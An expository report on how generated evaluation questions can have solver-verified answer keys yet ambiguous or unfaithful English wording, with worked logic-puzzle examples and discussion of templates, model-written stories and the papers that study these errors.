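# Surface-faithfulness of generated evaluation questions: correct answers, confusing wording, and filters that catch it

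## How a generated question gets a verified answer, and where the wording comes in

A test question worded by a machine is surface-faithful when it states the problem the answer key is for, clearly enough that every sensible reading leads to the answer in the key.

Surface-faithfulness matters when testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are large sets of questions with an answer key, and now generate many of the questions by program. Typically one program makes up a problem in symbols, another works out the answer, and a sentence template or a language model turns the symbols into English. The answer can be provably right for the symbols while the English is ambiguous, leaves something out or states a different problem. A model that answers the English correctly may then be marked wrong.

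### Why researchers generate questions

Once the questions in a hand-written benchmark are public, they end up in the text that companies use to train the next models. A high score may then reflect memory more than skill, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of programming tasks that the company released in August 2024 and much of the industry adopted, has become increasingly contaminated. OpenAI now recommends a different set. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites GSM1k, a newer test matched in difficulty to the school-maths set GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 13% lower on GSM1k, which gives some idea of the size of the effect.

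Writing questions by hand is expensive because it takes subject experts, and the work has to be repeated because each published dataset soon becomes training data. *Generating Domain Specific Natural Language SAT Reasoning Datasets* (Patra, Ramani and colleagues) gives these as reasons to automate it. A generator can keep producing new questions. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) keeps a frozen set of 1,440 reasoning problems so that every model faces the same test, and uses the same code to produce new ones when needed. *PuzzleClone* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) expanded 86 puzzles into 83,657.

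Generation also lets the builder set the difficulty, most simply by changing the number of conditions in a puzzle. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generated logic puzzles with 4 to 50 conditions. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 97.6% right on puzzles with fewer than 20 conditions and 78.0% on those with more than 30, where guessing would get 50%. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) also varies a problem's structure without changing its size, for instance by hiding a contradiction behind one long chain of inferences and one short one. Builders have to keep raising the difficulty as models improve. Three frontier models have since scored between 97% and 98% on a sample of 200 SATBench puzzles, according to *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

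A machine can compute the answer key, even for problems that no annotator would want to solve by hand. Zhang and colleagues call the method reverse construction, since the formal problem comes first and the text afterwards. In forward construction, somebody writes the text and somebody then has to translate it into formal terms, which people are not very good at. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) examined 275 entries of FOLIO, a logic benchmark built by forward construction, and found incorrect formulas in 42.5% of them. In reverse construction the formula cannot be a mistranslation, because it comes first, but the text written from it can be.

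### The pipeline

Most generated benchmarks go through roughly these steps:

1. A program samples a symbolic item, meaning a formal problem such as a formula, a short program or a database query, within the limits that the builder has set for size and structure.
2. A solver works out the answer. This gives the verified label: the answer that a solver, program or proof checker has established for the symbolic item.
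3. A renderer turns the symbolic item into question text. Rendering (the word also covers the resulting text) uses either fixed sentence patterns with slots, which is template rendering, or a language model that words the text freely, which is model-written rendering.
4. A filter discards items that look defective.
5. The model under test receives the text, and a program compares its answer with the verified label.

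In PuzzleClone, Xiong and colleagues write a formula template for the widely used solver Z3 and a corresponding sentence template for each kind of condition. The generator picks names and numbers at random and puts the same values into both. Z3 then works on the formula, while the puzzle shows the sentence. An error in a sentence template would leave every label unchanged and could appear in all the puzzles generated from the same original, as many as a thousand. Xiong and colleagues therefore also check the templates by regenerating each original puzzle from them.

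So the solver never receives the text, and the model under test never receives the formula. Wei and colleagues give the tested model a scenario, a list of conditions and a question, but withhold the table that links the symbols to the story. Only rendering connects the formula to the text, and the solver's proof does not cover that step.

Builders can make the symbolic side very reliable. Deveci and colleagues ran a second, separately written engine over the 11,400 evaluations in their released problems. It reproduced every stored answer they compared, and re-scoring the models with it changed no overall score by more than 0.1 percentage points. No check that strict exists for the English wording, because a solver cannot compute what a sentence means to its readers. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes the same problem in the opposite direction, when mathematical prose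 is translated into formal proof languages. A formal statement can pass the mechanical checks, and even have a proof, yet be a different theorem from the one the mathematician wrote.

Some pipelines get their answer key without a solver, but their questions can still have more than one correct answer. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns existing maths problems around by hiding one of the numbers, supplying the old answer as a given, and asking for the hidden number. The hidden number is guaranteed to be a correct answer, but it may not be the only one. For example, hiding the 3 in "what is 3 squared?" produces "which number squared gives 9?", which also admits −3. Zhao and colleagues therefore have a language model try each new problem and discard those without a unique answer. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the behaviour of software environments,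 includes a similar filter, in which a language model decides whether a competent solver could produce a different output that is just as defensible.

### Three musicians

A Boolean variable stands for a statement that is either true or false. Take three of them, from a puzzle in SATBench:

- A: Alice performs jazz.
- B: Bob performs jazz.
- C: Carol performs rock.

A Boolean formula combines variables with *and*, *or* and *not*. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause is one or more literals joined by *or*. The *or* is inclusive, so "A or B" also holds when Alice and Bob both perform jazz. Solvers usually work on a list of clauses that must all hold. The list is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

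"Not C or B" is equivalent to "if C, then B", since both are false only when C is true and B is false. Renderers often use the "if" wording, which is better English.

The puzzle has four conditions:

| Clause | In English |
|---|---|
| C | Carol performs rock. |
| not B or A | If Bob performs jazz, Alice performs jazz. |
| not A | Alice does not perform jazz. |
| not C or B | If Carol performs rock, Bob performs jazz. |

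The four conditions cannot all hold. Two of them are simply that Carol performs rock and that Alice does not perform jazz. Since A is false, "not B or A" requires B to be false, so Bob does not perform jazz. But since C is true, "not C or B" requires B to be true, so Bob does perform jazz. Each step was forced and the results contradict each other, so the verified label is "unsatisfiable". If any one condition is removed, the other three can hold together.

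Suppose the renderer misplaces a negation and writes the condition about Carol and Bob as "If Carol does not perform rock, Bob performs jazz." In symbols this is "C or B". Carol does perform rock, so the sentence is now true whether or not Bob performs jazz. Every sentence in the puzzle is therefore true when C is true and A and B are false, meaning that Carol performs rock and nobody performs jazz.

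The text has a solution, so the label "unsatisfiable" is correct for the formula but wrong for the text. A model that works carefully through the sentences answers "satisfiable" and is marked wrong, while a model that gives up and guesses "unsatisfiable" is marked right. The error can't be detected from the text alone, because the bad sentence is grammatical and fits the story as well as the correct one would. Wei and colleagues found an error of exactly this form when they checked a sample of their puzzles by hand.

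### Readings, and what makes a text faithful or clear

A reading of a text is a symbolic item that a competent reader could reasonably take the text to state. Some texts have several readings. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book", which may mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same one.

Write *s* for the symbolic item, *t* for the text, *I*(*t*) for the set of readings of *t*, and Ans(*s*) for the answer to *s*. Then:

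- *t* is faithful if *s*, or an item equivalent to *s*, is in *I*(*t*).
- *t* is clear if Ans(*s′*) is the same for every *s′* in *I*(*t*).
- *t* is surface-faithful if it is both faithful and clear.

This report does not use "faithfulness" in the other senses found in language model research, such as whether a summary is true to its source or whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer.

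A surface-faithful text is safe to score against the verified label. Because it is faithful, at least one of its readings has the label as its answer, and because it is clear, all its other readings have the same answer. But a text that is safe to score is not always surface-faithful, because a text that misstates the formula can still have the same answer. If the renderer had written "Bob performs jazz exactly when Carol performs rock", it would have stated a stronger condition than the formula contains, but the puzzle would still have been impossible.

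Two formulas are logically equivalent if they are true under exactly the same assignments. By that standard, all unsatisfiable formulas are equivalent, since none of them is ever true, and the musicians puzzle would count as the same problem as any other contradiction. The comparison therefore has to match each condition, such as "not C or B", with the sentence that states it. It also requires symbols with fixed meanings. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) illustrates this with a formula about cubes, in which nothing makes the symbol "Cube" mean "is a cube" rather than "is a room". In a generated benchmark, the list that ties A to Alice and jazz fixes these meanings, and it is part of the symbolic item.

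All four combinations of faithful and clear can occur:

| The text is | Symbolic item | Text | Answer to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| faithful and clear | the musicians puzzle (unsatisfiable) | "… If Carol performs rock, Bob performs jazz." | unsatisfiable |
| clear but unfaithful | the musicians puzzle (unsatisfiable) | "… If Carol does not perform rock, Bob performs jazz." | satisfiable |
| faithful but unclear | A or B; A; B (satisfiable) | "Either Alice or Bob performs jazz. Alice performs jazz. Bob performs jazz." | satisfiable if "either … or" allows both, otherwise unsatisfiable |
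| neither | not A or not B; A; B (unsatisfiable) | the same three sentences about Alice and Bob | the same two answers, but on no reading does the opening sentence mean "not A or not B" |

The three sentences about Alice and Bob appear twice in the table because their faithfulness depends on the item they came from, while their clarity depends only on the text.

Clark and Katz apply the definition used here to translation in the opposite direction, from sentence to formula. They call a formula faithful to a sentence if it is equivalent to at least one admissible interpretation. Mohammad and Sheikh instead give each interpretation a probability and require the formula to match interpretations that make up nearly all of the total. A formula that matches only one of two equally likely interpretations reaches one half and fails, so their measure counts ambiguity as a kind of unfaithfulness. For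 test questions, it is more useful to separate ambiguity from unfaithfulness, because an ambiguous text may still have a single right answer.

"Clear" is a weaker demand than "unambiguous". Brunello and colleagues call a sentence ambiguous when several non-equivalent formulas are defensible for it, with the meaning of the symbols fixed, and they list "either … or" as a common source of ambiguity. Wei and colleagues use the phrase in their puzzle about musicians: "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz." They intend the inclusive *or*, whereas Brunello and colleagues, when they have to choose, take "either … or" as exclusive. The sentence is ambiguous by Brunello and colleagues' definition, yet the puzzle is clear, because its conditions are already impossible to satisfy and the exclusive reading only adds a restriction. In a satisfiable puzzle, the extra restriction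 might remove the only solution.

The weak point is *I*(*t*), because nobody can list every reasonable reading of an English text, and competent people disagree about which readings are reasonable. The two reviewers who checked FOLIO for Brunello and colleagues were both trained in logic, yet before discussing their judgments they disagreed in 10.2% of cases about whether a sentence was ambiguous. On MALLS, a set of sentence and formula pairs generated by GPT-4, the rate was 13%.

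A builder can at least shrink the set with instructions. Wei and colleagues tell the tested model that the scenario imposes no rules of its own and that all choices are independent unless a condition links them. Without that instruction, a reader might well assume that a musician sticks to one genre, though no clause requires it. In the definitions, the text *t* is therefore everything the model receives, including instructions.

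## How the wording goes wrong

Rendering fails in a few recurring ways. The same badly worded sentence can change the answer to one puzzle but not another, because its effect usually depends on the rest of the question.

### Misplaced negations

The sentence that spoiled the musicians puzzle is modeled on a real error. The formula for another SATBench puzzle, about people and projects, includes the clause "not x(2,0) or x(2,1)". Here x(2,0) means that Dr. Brown has project 0, and x(2,1) that Dr. Brown has project 1, so the clause means "if Dr. Brown has project 0, Dr. Brown has project 1". But when Wei and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that the language model had begun the condition with "If Dr. Brown is not assigned project 0". The second half was correct, but the model had kept the "not", which should be removed when "not P or Q" is reworded with "if".

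| Dr. Brown has project 0 | Dr. Brown has project 1 | The clause | The sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | false | true |
| no | yes | true | true |
| no | no | true | false |

The error can change the answer in either direction. If the other conditions require Dr. Brown to have project 0 but not project 1, the clause is violated but the sentence is not, so the formula is unsatisfiable while the text may have a solution. If they require Dr. Brown to have neither project, the sentence is violated but the clause is not, so the text has no solution while the formula may have one.

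Many puzzles would keep their labels despite the error. The clause and the sentence agree whenever Dr. Brown has project 1, so a satisfiable puzzle keeps its label if at least one of its solutions gives him that project. An unsatisfiable puzzle keeps its label if it contains a contradiction that does not involve this clause.

A negation can also be in the right place but have an unclear scope. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for judging syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One of the competition's problems has the premises "It is not true that any flower is a plant" and "All things that are roses are flowers", and the conclusion that some roses are not plants. If the first premise means that no flower is a plant, the conclusion follows, as long as roses exist. If it means that not every flower is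 a plant, the conclusion does not follow, because the exceptions might all be tulips.

The answer key used the "no flower" reading and the system used the other. Most English speakers would probably choose the key's reading, but the same phrase accounts for five of the system's 21 errors on 500 validation problems. Another error came from "Something that is a living organism is a mammal". In the key, "something" means "some living organism", but the system read it as "every living organism". The problem's other premise is that all people are living organisms, and its conclusion, that all people are mammals, follows only on the system's reading.

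### Connectives with two readings

When "Either Alice or Bob performs jazz" stands alone as a condition, the exclusive reading is stricter because it rules out both of them performing jazz. A reader who wrongly adopts it may conclude that a satisfiable puzzle is impossible, but this mistake cannot make an impossible puzzle seem satisfiable.

The effect reverses when "or" is in the "if" part of a rule. Reading "or" as inclusive makes "If either A or B, then C" stricter, because the rule then also applies when A and B are both true. The inclusive reading can create contradictions here.

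This happened with ProverQA, a benchmark that pairs model-written text with labels validated by a theorem prover. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, gave ProverQA problems to five language models and, when a model answered "uncertain", translated the premises into formulas and ran a theorem prover on them. In 56 of the cases that the prover then decided, the translated premises contradicted each other. In 17 of those 56, the translation used an inclusive "or" for an "either … or" that ProverQA's generator uses in the exclusive sense. These counts pool all five models, so they may include the same problem more than once.

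In one of these problems, the question is whether a character named Michelle is creative. One premise is that everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves. Another is that Michelle cannot express herself, and several others together imply that she thinks outside the box. If "or" is inclusive, the first premise applies to Michelle because she thinks outside the box, so the premises contradict each other. If "or" is exclusive, the first premise applies only to people who do exactly one of the two things, so Michelle must do both and there is no contradiction. The remaining premises then imply that she is not creative, which is the answer in the key.

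The prover used the inclusive version and returned the opposite answer. Any statement follows from contradictory premises, and the program tried to prove "Michelle is creative" before its negation. Across the experiment's four benchmarks, 69 of the prover's 378 answers came from contradictory formulas, and 28 of those matched the key by luck.

It would be unfair to blame all of this on careless translation. At least three other premises in Michelle's problem include the words "but not both", and this one does not, so a careful reader could reasonably conclude that it is inclusive.

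There is also no general rule for a model to learn, because ProverQA's convention is the opposite of SATBench's. The choice can even vary by phrase. Brunello and colleagues read "either … or" as exclusive, but they use the inclusive reading for sentences of the form "X can be categorized as A, B, and C", where the categories may or may not overlap.

### Unstated conventions

Sometimes every word has a settled meaning and the answer still depends on a rule that the text leaves out. A standard example is "all A are B" when there may be no A at all. In modern logic the sentence is true if nothing is an A, because nothing is then an A without being a B. In Aristotle's logic it implies that some A is B, and therefore that at least one A exists. Consider this argument:

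- All unicorns are horned animals.
- All horned animals are mammals.
- Therefore some unicorns are mammals.

The argument is valid by Aristotle's convention and invalid by the modern one. Kartáč and colleagues confirmed with the organisers that the syllogism competition follows Aristotle. Prover9, the theorem prover in their system, follows modern logic, so they had to add the missing existence statements to the formulas before running it. An answer key computed with Prover9 alone would label the unicorn argument invalid.

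Even the word "valid" can depend on an unstated convention. One problem gives the premises that no birds are fish and that every bird is an animal, and concludes that some animals are birds. Given that birds exist, this follows from the second premise alone. The answer key marks it invalid because a syllogism must connect the two terms of its conclusion through a third term that appears only in the premises, and "birds" appears in both premises and the conclusion. A reader who takes "valid" to mean "the conclusion follows" gets the problem wrong.

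Statistics has many such conventions. Suppose a question gives the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and asks for the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. For each pair, the calculation multiplies the two numbers' differences from their averages, and these products add up to 4. Dividing 4 by the number of pairs gives the population covariance, about 1.33, while dividing by one less than that number gives the sample covariance, 2. Both are standard, and the answer key contains whichever one the builder's software computes. The builder may never have consciously chosen between them, since NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, by default divides by *n* − 1 for covariance but by *n* for variance.

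### Missing context

A verifier's answer depends on its settings, which the reader may not see. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) first tested models on about 1,000 C programs, with labels from CBMC, a tool that checks such programs for errors. The models had to decide whether each program would run without problems such as buffer overflows or division by zero. For some programs, the verdict depended on command-line options that were passed to CBMC but not given to the models. Other verdicts depended on the computer, the compiler or the version of the C standard. Bayer and colleagues removed the problematic programs, which left only 179.

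For their next benchmark, they wrote many of these assumptions into the question. Suppose a program requests memory with malloc and uses it without checking that the request succeeded. The program is unsafe only if malloc can fail, so the prompt tells the model to assume it never does. The prompt also names the data model, which fixes the size of numbers in memory. Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 in a variable of type "long" overflows under the 32-bit model that most of the tasks use, but not under the 64-bit model that the rest use.

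Questions about data analysis have the same problem on a larger scale, because the analysis behind an answer involves many small choices. The answers in BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, depend on reference programs, so a question can leave out something that the program does, even though the questions do not come from formulas. Domain experts reviewed 50 of the tasks and revised 17. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, broke the revisions down into 24 issues, of which 21 were missing or ambiguous information in the instructions. The other three were errors in the reference answers. Two of these occurred in tasks whose instructions were also unclear, and only one was a plain factual mistake, a gene wrongly listed as protein-coding.

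Some questions omit choices of method. One asks which genes differ in activity between patients and a control group but does not mention that the reference program also adjusts for sex. Another depends on a statistical technique for which the program keeps 100 components, a number a solver would have to guess.

Ordinary words can also make a question ambiguous. One question asks for the average density of certain sites on the chromosomes, which could mean the total number of sites divided by the total length, or the average of the chromosomes' separate densities. If one chromosome has 10 sites over a length of 100 and another has 5 sites over a length of 10, the first reading gives about 0.14 and the second gives 0.3.

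Tu and colleagues attribute such gaps to the curse of knowledge: people who have already written an analysis find their own choices obvious and forget to state them. Expert review does not always catch these gaps. In another task, the reference program drops two samples, but the question does not mention this, and the experts who revised the benchmark did not flag it. Not every omission is a defect. In their own audits, Tu and colleagues ignore details that a solver can find by opening the data files, such as column names, and report only choices that the solver cannot find there, such as thresholds.

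Logic puzzles can leave out facts as well as methods. In one ProverQA problem, the label "true" depends on a rule that any stealthy or agile snake is adaptable. The rule has to apply to a character named Forest, but none of the 22 premises states that Forest is a snake, so taken literally they support only "uncertain". Most people would fill the gap without noticing, especially since another premise begins "If Forest is a carnivorous snake".

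Filling gaps with common sense can also lead to a wrong answer. In one FOLIO problem, a premise places Beijing in Northern China, and the question is whether Beijing is in southern China. The label is "uncertain" because, as Canoğlu and Qara point out, no premise rules out a city being in both. A reader who uses common sense gets Forest right and Beijing wrong, and a strictly literal reader does the reverse.

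### Stories that add constraints

A story can also suggest a constraint that isn't in the formula. Many assignment puzzles give each person exactly one job, so a reader may assume that Dr. Brown can have only one project, which adds the clause "not x(2,0) or not x(2,1)". Suppose the conditions are that Dr. Brown has project 0 and that, if Dr. Brown has project 0, Dr. Brown also has project 1. The formula is satisfiable with Dr. Brown on both projects, but adding the assumed limit makes it unsatisfiable.

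Like an exclusive "or", an assumed constraint of this kind threatens only the label "satisfiable".

Wei and colleagues guard against invented constraints in both the story and the instructions. The musicians' story states that each performer may choose one genre, both or neither. If models often invented constraints anyway, they should do worse on satisfiable puzzles than on unsatisfiable ones. On SATBench's easiest puzzles, the models averaged 82.4% on satisfiable puzzles and 70.1% on unsatisfiable ones. This is only weak evidence that the precautions work, because a model that fails to find a contradiction may answer "satisfiable" by default.

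Readers sometimes add content that nothing in the text suggests, and then the fault is theirs. People and language models tend to accept an argument more readily when its conclusion fits what they know about the world. When Kartáč and colleagues asked a small model directly whether syllogisms were valid, its accuracy differed by about 15 points on average between valid and invalid arguments and between plausible and implausible ones. The difference fell to about 2 points when the same model only translated the sentences and a theorem prover judged validity. Rewording the syllogisms would have been the wrong fix, because the task was to judge each argument regardless of its subject.

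### Leftovers from the generator

The label "Project 0" comes from the formula. Programmers usually count from zero, and the renderer copied the number into a story where a person would have written "project 1" or given the project a name. This looks odd but does no harm, because each label refers to the same project throughout.

Database names in a question can cause more serious problems. For example, a generator might start from a query for the average of the column "amt" over all orders where the column "st" equals 3, and write "What is the average amt of orders with st 3?" A model given a description of the columns only has to look up what the abbreviations mean. If the generator instead guesses at the code's meaning and writes "cancelled orders" when 3 stands for "shipped", the question is about the wrong orders. If the test is to write the query, leaving the column names in makes the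 question easier by giving away part of the answer.

Some of the remaining cases are just stilted English. One syllogism concludes that "A subset of electronic devices is not composed of computers", which in context can only sensibly mean that some electronic devices are not computers. But the small model in Kartáč and colleagues' system translated the end of the sentence as a new category, "noncomputer", which the prover could not connect with "computer" in the premises. They count this as their system's mistake, which seems fair.

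Lists of writing errors do not separate minor errors from more serious ones. *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ten kinds of error in questions that models write from a passage and a target answer. Its linguistic errors include both spelling mistakes, which usually don't stop a reader from understanding the question, and vagueness, which can leave a question with several answers.

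### What the errors do to the answer

For scoring, what matters is how the answers to a text's reasonable readings compare with the verified label.

If no reading of a question matches its label, the label is wrong for the text. A misplaced negation or a wrong name can cause this. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, Tu and colleagues found an instruction to analyse one data file when the reference solution reads another. A model may fail the task because it followed such an instruction correctly.

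If some readings of a question match the label and others do not, more than one answer is defensible. The questions about "either … or", the existence of unicorns and covariance are examples, unless the rest of the text makes clear which reading is meant. The score on such questions partly measures whether the model guessed the builder's convention. Adding a few words, such as "but not both" or "divide by *n* − 1", usually fixes the wording.

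If every reading of a question matches the label, awkward wording only makes the question harder to read. A weak model may still lose some marks, as happened with "noncomputer", but the label is right. Builders can also worry too much about such cases. The experts who revised BixBench told solvers to report one result as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the model that grades the answers accepts both.

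The same type of error can fall under any of these headings, depending on the item. Builders therefore have to sort errors question by question, and a model's score is of little help. Kartáč and colleagues read through the 21 validation problems their system had got wrong and attributed nine to ambiguous wording or the special rules of syllogisms, ten to incorrect answers in the key, and only two to clear mistakes by the system.

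## Templates and model-written text

How often wording errors occur depends largely on whether a template or a language model writes the questions. A faulty template repeats the same mistake every time, but a person can proofread it in a minute. A language model writes each sentence from scratch, so any sentence may contain a new mistake. However, template sentences are repetitive, and a model that does well when tested on them may still struggle with ordinary prose.

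### Templates

Es-sebbani and colleagues rendered their problems both ways. Their puzzles are 2-SAT problems, which are lists of clauses with at most two literals each. For template rendering, a program puts names into one of six sentence patterns. The clause "A or not B" then becomes one of these:

| Theme | Sentence |
|---|---|
| plain logic | Either A is true or B is false (or both). |
| passing a letter | Either Alice has the letter or Bob doesn't have the letter (or both). |
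| two teams | Either Alice is on the Red team or Bob is on the Blue team. |
| a party | Alice attends or Bob doesn't attend (or both). |
| room lighting | Room 1 is lit or room 2 is dark (or both). |
| door locks | Door 1 is open or door 2 is closed (or both). |

The rendering is invertible, so a program can turn each sentence back into the clause it came from. Es-sebbani and colleagues conclude that the templates preserve the logic by construction.

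That guarantee doesn't rule out a wrong template, because a wrong template can be invertible too. For example, if a template renders every clause "P or Q" as "If P, then Q", a program that knows this rule can recover every clause, but a reader will take each sentence to mean "(not P) or Q". Someone still has to read the template, although one reading covers every puzzle made from it.

The team template shows why the reading matters. It is the only one of the six without "or both", so a reader could take its "either … or" as exclusive. In one family of puzzles, that would be fatal. These puzzles force a variable to be true with a pair of clauses such as "A or B" and "A or not B":

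- Either Alice is on the Red team or Bob is on the Red team.
- Either Alice is on the Red team or Bob is on the Blue team.

If "or" is inclusive, Alice must be on the Red team. If it is exclusive, the first sentence puts Alice and Bob on different teams and the second puts them on the same team, so any puzzle with such a pair of sentences has no solution. The answer key lists all these puzzles as solvable. Two more words in the template would have ruled out the exclusive reading, but the models evidently used the inclusive one anyway, since Es-sebbani and colleagues found similar accuracy with all six templates.

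Templates can also hide repetition, since the same problem looks new with different names in it. Xiong and colleagues generated 1,000 variants of each of their 86 original puzzles, then looked for duplicates by comparing the underlying settings and ignoring names. Thirty-two of the originals had produced duplicates, and one had produced 678.

Whether stiff wording is a drawback depends on the purpose of the test. Fixed patterns make the logical formula easy to recognise, which helps when the test is meant to measure logic and depend as little as possible on reading comprehension.

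### Stories written by a model

For the model-written version, Es-sebbani and colleagues had a language model turn the clauses into a spy, heist or detective story. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes a short introduction that presents the characters and objects.
2. For each clause, a program describes the two literals in words, such as "the butler is innocent" and "the detective is the murderer". The model then writes two or three sentences to convey that at least one of these is true, and possibly both.
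3. A validator, which is also a language model, reads the new paragraph and names the two entities it is mainly about.
4. For each of the two, the validator chooses which of two states the paragraph indicates, for example innocent or guilty.
5. A program compares the result with the original clause. If they differ, the model tries again, up to three times. After that, the program falls back on a template sentence with "or both".

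Of the clauses, 95.4% passed on the first attempt, 1.3% passed on a retry, and the remaining 3.3% ended up with the template. Retrying therefore fixed fewer than a third of the clauses that failed at first. Es-sebbani and colleagues take these figures to mean that the stories are usually faithful.

Accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the stories than on template text with a similar number of clauses. An answer counted as correct if it gave a working solution to a solvable puzzle or recognised that a puzzle was impossible. Detective stories were the hardest, followed by spy stories and then heists.

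### Where the 25 points went

Es-sebbani and colleagues think that the stories contain all the information but bury it in distracting detail. This is plausible, because adding irrelevant clauses to template text in a separate experiment also lowered accuracy on most kinds of puzzle. They also write that models can recover the clauses from a story when explicitly asked to, which would be good evidence. But the section they cite is about puzzles made from two copies of one formula, and it describes no such test.

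The validator cannot settle the matter, because it never checks how the two statements are connected. Take the clause "the butler is innocent or the detective is the murderer". Each of these paragraphs mentions the right two people with the right states, and so could pass:

| Paragraph | What a reader may take it to mean |
|---|---|
| The butler is innocent, and the detective is the murderer. | Both statements are true, which is stricter than the clause. |
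| If the butler is innocent, the detective is the murderer. | The butler is guilty or the detective is the murderer, which is a different clause. |
| The cook swore that either the butler was innocent or the detective was the murderer. | Possibly nothing, if the cook is lying. |

The instructions to the writer make the last kind of sentence more likely, because they suggest conveying the rule through witness testimony, and witnesses in detective stories often lie.

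The validator's question about states also fits the task badly. A correct paragraph leaves open whether the butler is innocent, but the validator has to choose between innocent and guilty and can't answer "the paragraph doesn't settle this". The question is easiest to answer when a paragraph wrongly asserts both statements, so the check may even favour paragraphs that join the statements with "and" over those that use "or".

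Reading one paragraph at a time also misses constraints that come from the story as a whole. Readers of detective stories usually expect one murderer, so they may reject a correct solution if the formula allows several. This would help explain why detective stories were the hardest, but Es-sebbani and colleagues' explanation, that such stories are more indirect, fits equally well.

These errors would affect different sets of puzzles. Replacing "or" with "and" makes a puzzle stricter, so it can spoil only solvable puzzles. Ignoring an unreliable witness removes a condition, which can spoil both solvable and impossible puzzles. A solvable puzzle stays solvable, but the model's solution may break the ignored condition and count as wrong. An impossible puzzle may become solvable. The impossible puzzles here are especially fragile because each rests on a chain of implications from a statement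 to its opposite and back, and removing any link makes the puzzle solvable.

Even a low error rate would add up over a long story. If one paragraph in a hundred misstated its clause, independently of the others, a story with 50 clauses would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Some of those errors would leave the answer unchanged. The real rate is unknown, so undetected errors may account for much or very little of the 25 points.

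Length may also have contributed. Es-sebbani and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the model reaches its output limit, which happened to one model in 30.5% of cases. If stories lead to longer reasoning, they will cause more of these failures even when the wording is perfect. To separate the explanations, somebody could have a strong model write out the clauses of each story, compare them with the originals (a round-trip check), and hand-check a sample of the mismatches.

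### Paraphrasing a template

A builder can also combine the two methods by generating a sentence from a template and having someone reword it. *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight* (Wang, Berant and Liang, 2015) introduced this approach to train semantic parsers, programs that translate ordinary questions into formal queries. A grammar generated each query together with a clumsy English sentence with the same meaning, and crowd workers rewrote the sentence in natural English. The workers did not need to understand the query, and rewording a sentence is much easier than writing a formal query.

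*GroundCocoa* (Kohli, Kumar and Sun, 2024) uses the same idea for a test about booking flights. Each question describes what a traveller wants and lists five flights, only one of which is suitable. A program chooses two to six features, such as price and ticket class, and links the traveller's wishes with "and" and "or". Templates then express each wish and its negation, for example that the travel time "should be more than 22 hours and 30 minutes" or that it should not be.

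GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased the result in two stages, first rewording each "or" statement on its own and then the whole request. Kohli and colleagues checked every request by hand against the template sentences and corrected it where necessary. This was manageable because the 4,849 test questions use only 728 different requests, each combined with several sets of flights. They do not report how many requests needed correcting, which would have been a useful measure of how often a model changes the meaning.

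The main advantage over the mystery stories is that the template sentence is already a complete English statement, so a reviewer can compare two English texts without knowing any logic. Small shifts in meaning are still easy to miss. For example, "not more than 22 hours and 30 minutes" might become "under 22 and a half hours", which wrongly excludes a flight of exactly that length.

The method also passes on any ambiguity in the template. A paraphraser who sees only "Either Alice or Bob performs jazz" might reword it as "Exactly one of Alice and Bob performs jazz". The new sentence is clear, but it is unfaithful if the formula uses an inclusive "or". The paraphraser should see the formula, or at least a template that includes "or both".

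Paraphrases may still not sound like real questions. Herzig and Berant (2019) point out in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing* that parsers trained on paraphrases often do poorly with real users, whose language is different. This makes a benchmark less realistic without making its answer key wrong.

### Statements that the model takes to be false

Many puzzles are set in invented worlds, partly to stop a model answering from memory. GroundCocoa includes deliberately odd requests, such as a minimum number of layovers. A model writing the text might "correct" such details.

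Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested this with nine open-weight models. The models wrote sentences from lists of simple facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. In a second version of each list, Kochelka and colleagues swapped in other real names, places or dates to make the facts false. In a third, they used invented ones. Another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithful each text was on a scale from 1 to 5.

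The average rating was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for invented ones and 4.44 for false ones. These differences are tiny and may come from the judge, Kimi K3. On a sample that people had also rated, its ratings were too high by 0.35 points for true facts but by only 0.16 for false ones. That 0.19-point gap is about four times the difference between the averages for true and false facts. With a second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the penalty for false facts was 0.177 points, but its ratings agreed less well with the human ones.

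Model size mattered more. In English, large models averaged 4.97 and small ones 4.70. Small and medium-sized models also added unsupported details about twice as often when the facts were invented or false, while large models rarely did so in any case.

Still, a few errors would have ruined a puzzle. Llama 4 Scout was given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the true date, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album because the singer had not been born yet. An explicit instruction to treat the data as authoritative did not reduce the average penalty.

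So an invented setting seems to add little risk if the builder uses a large model. But the experiment used only plain facts, without the "or" and "if" that cause so much trouble in logic puzzles. Texts also became less faithful as the number of facts grew, and the longest lists had only nine facts.

### From symbols to prose and back

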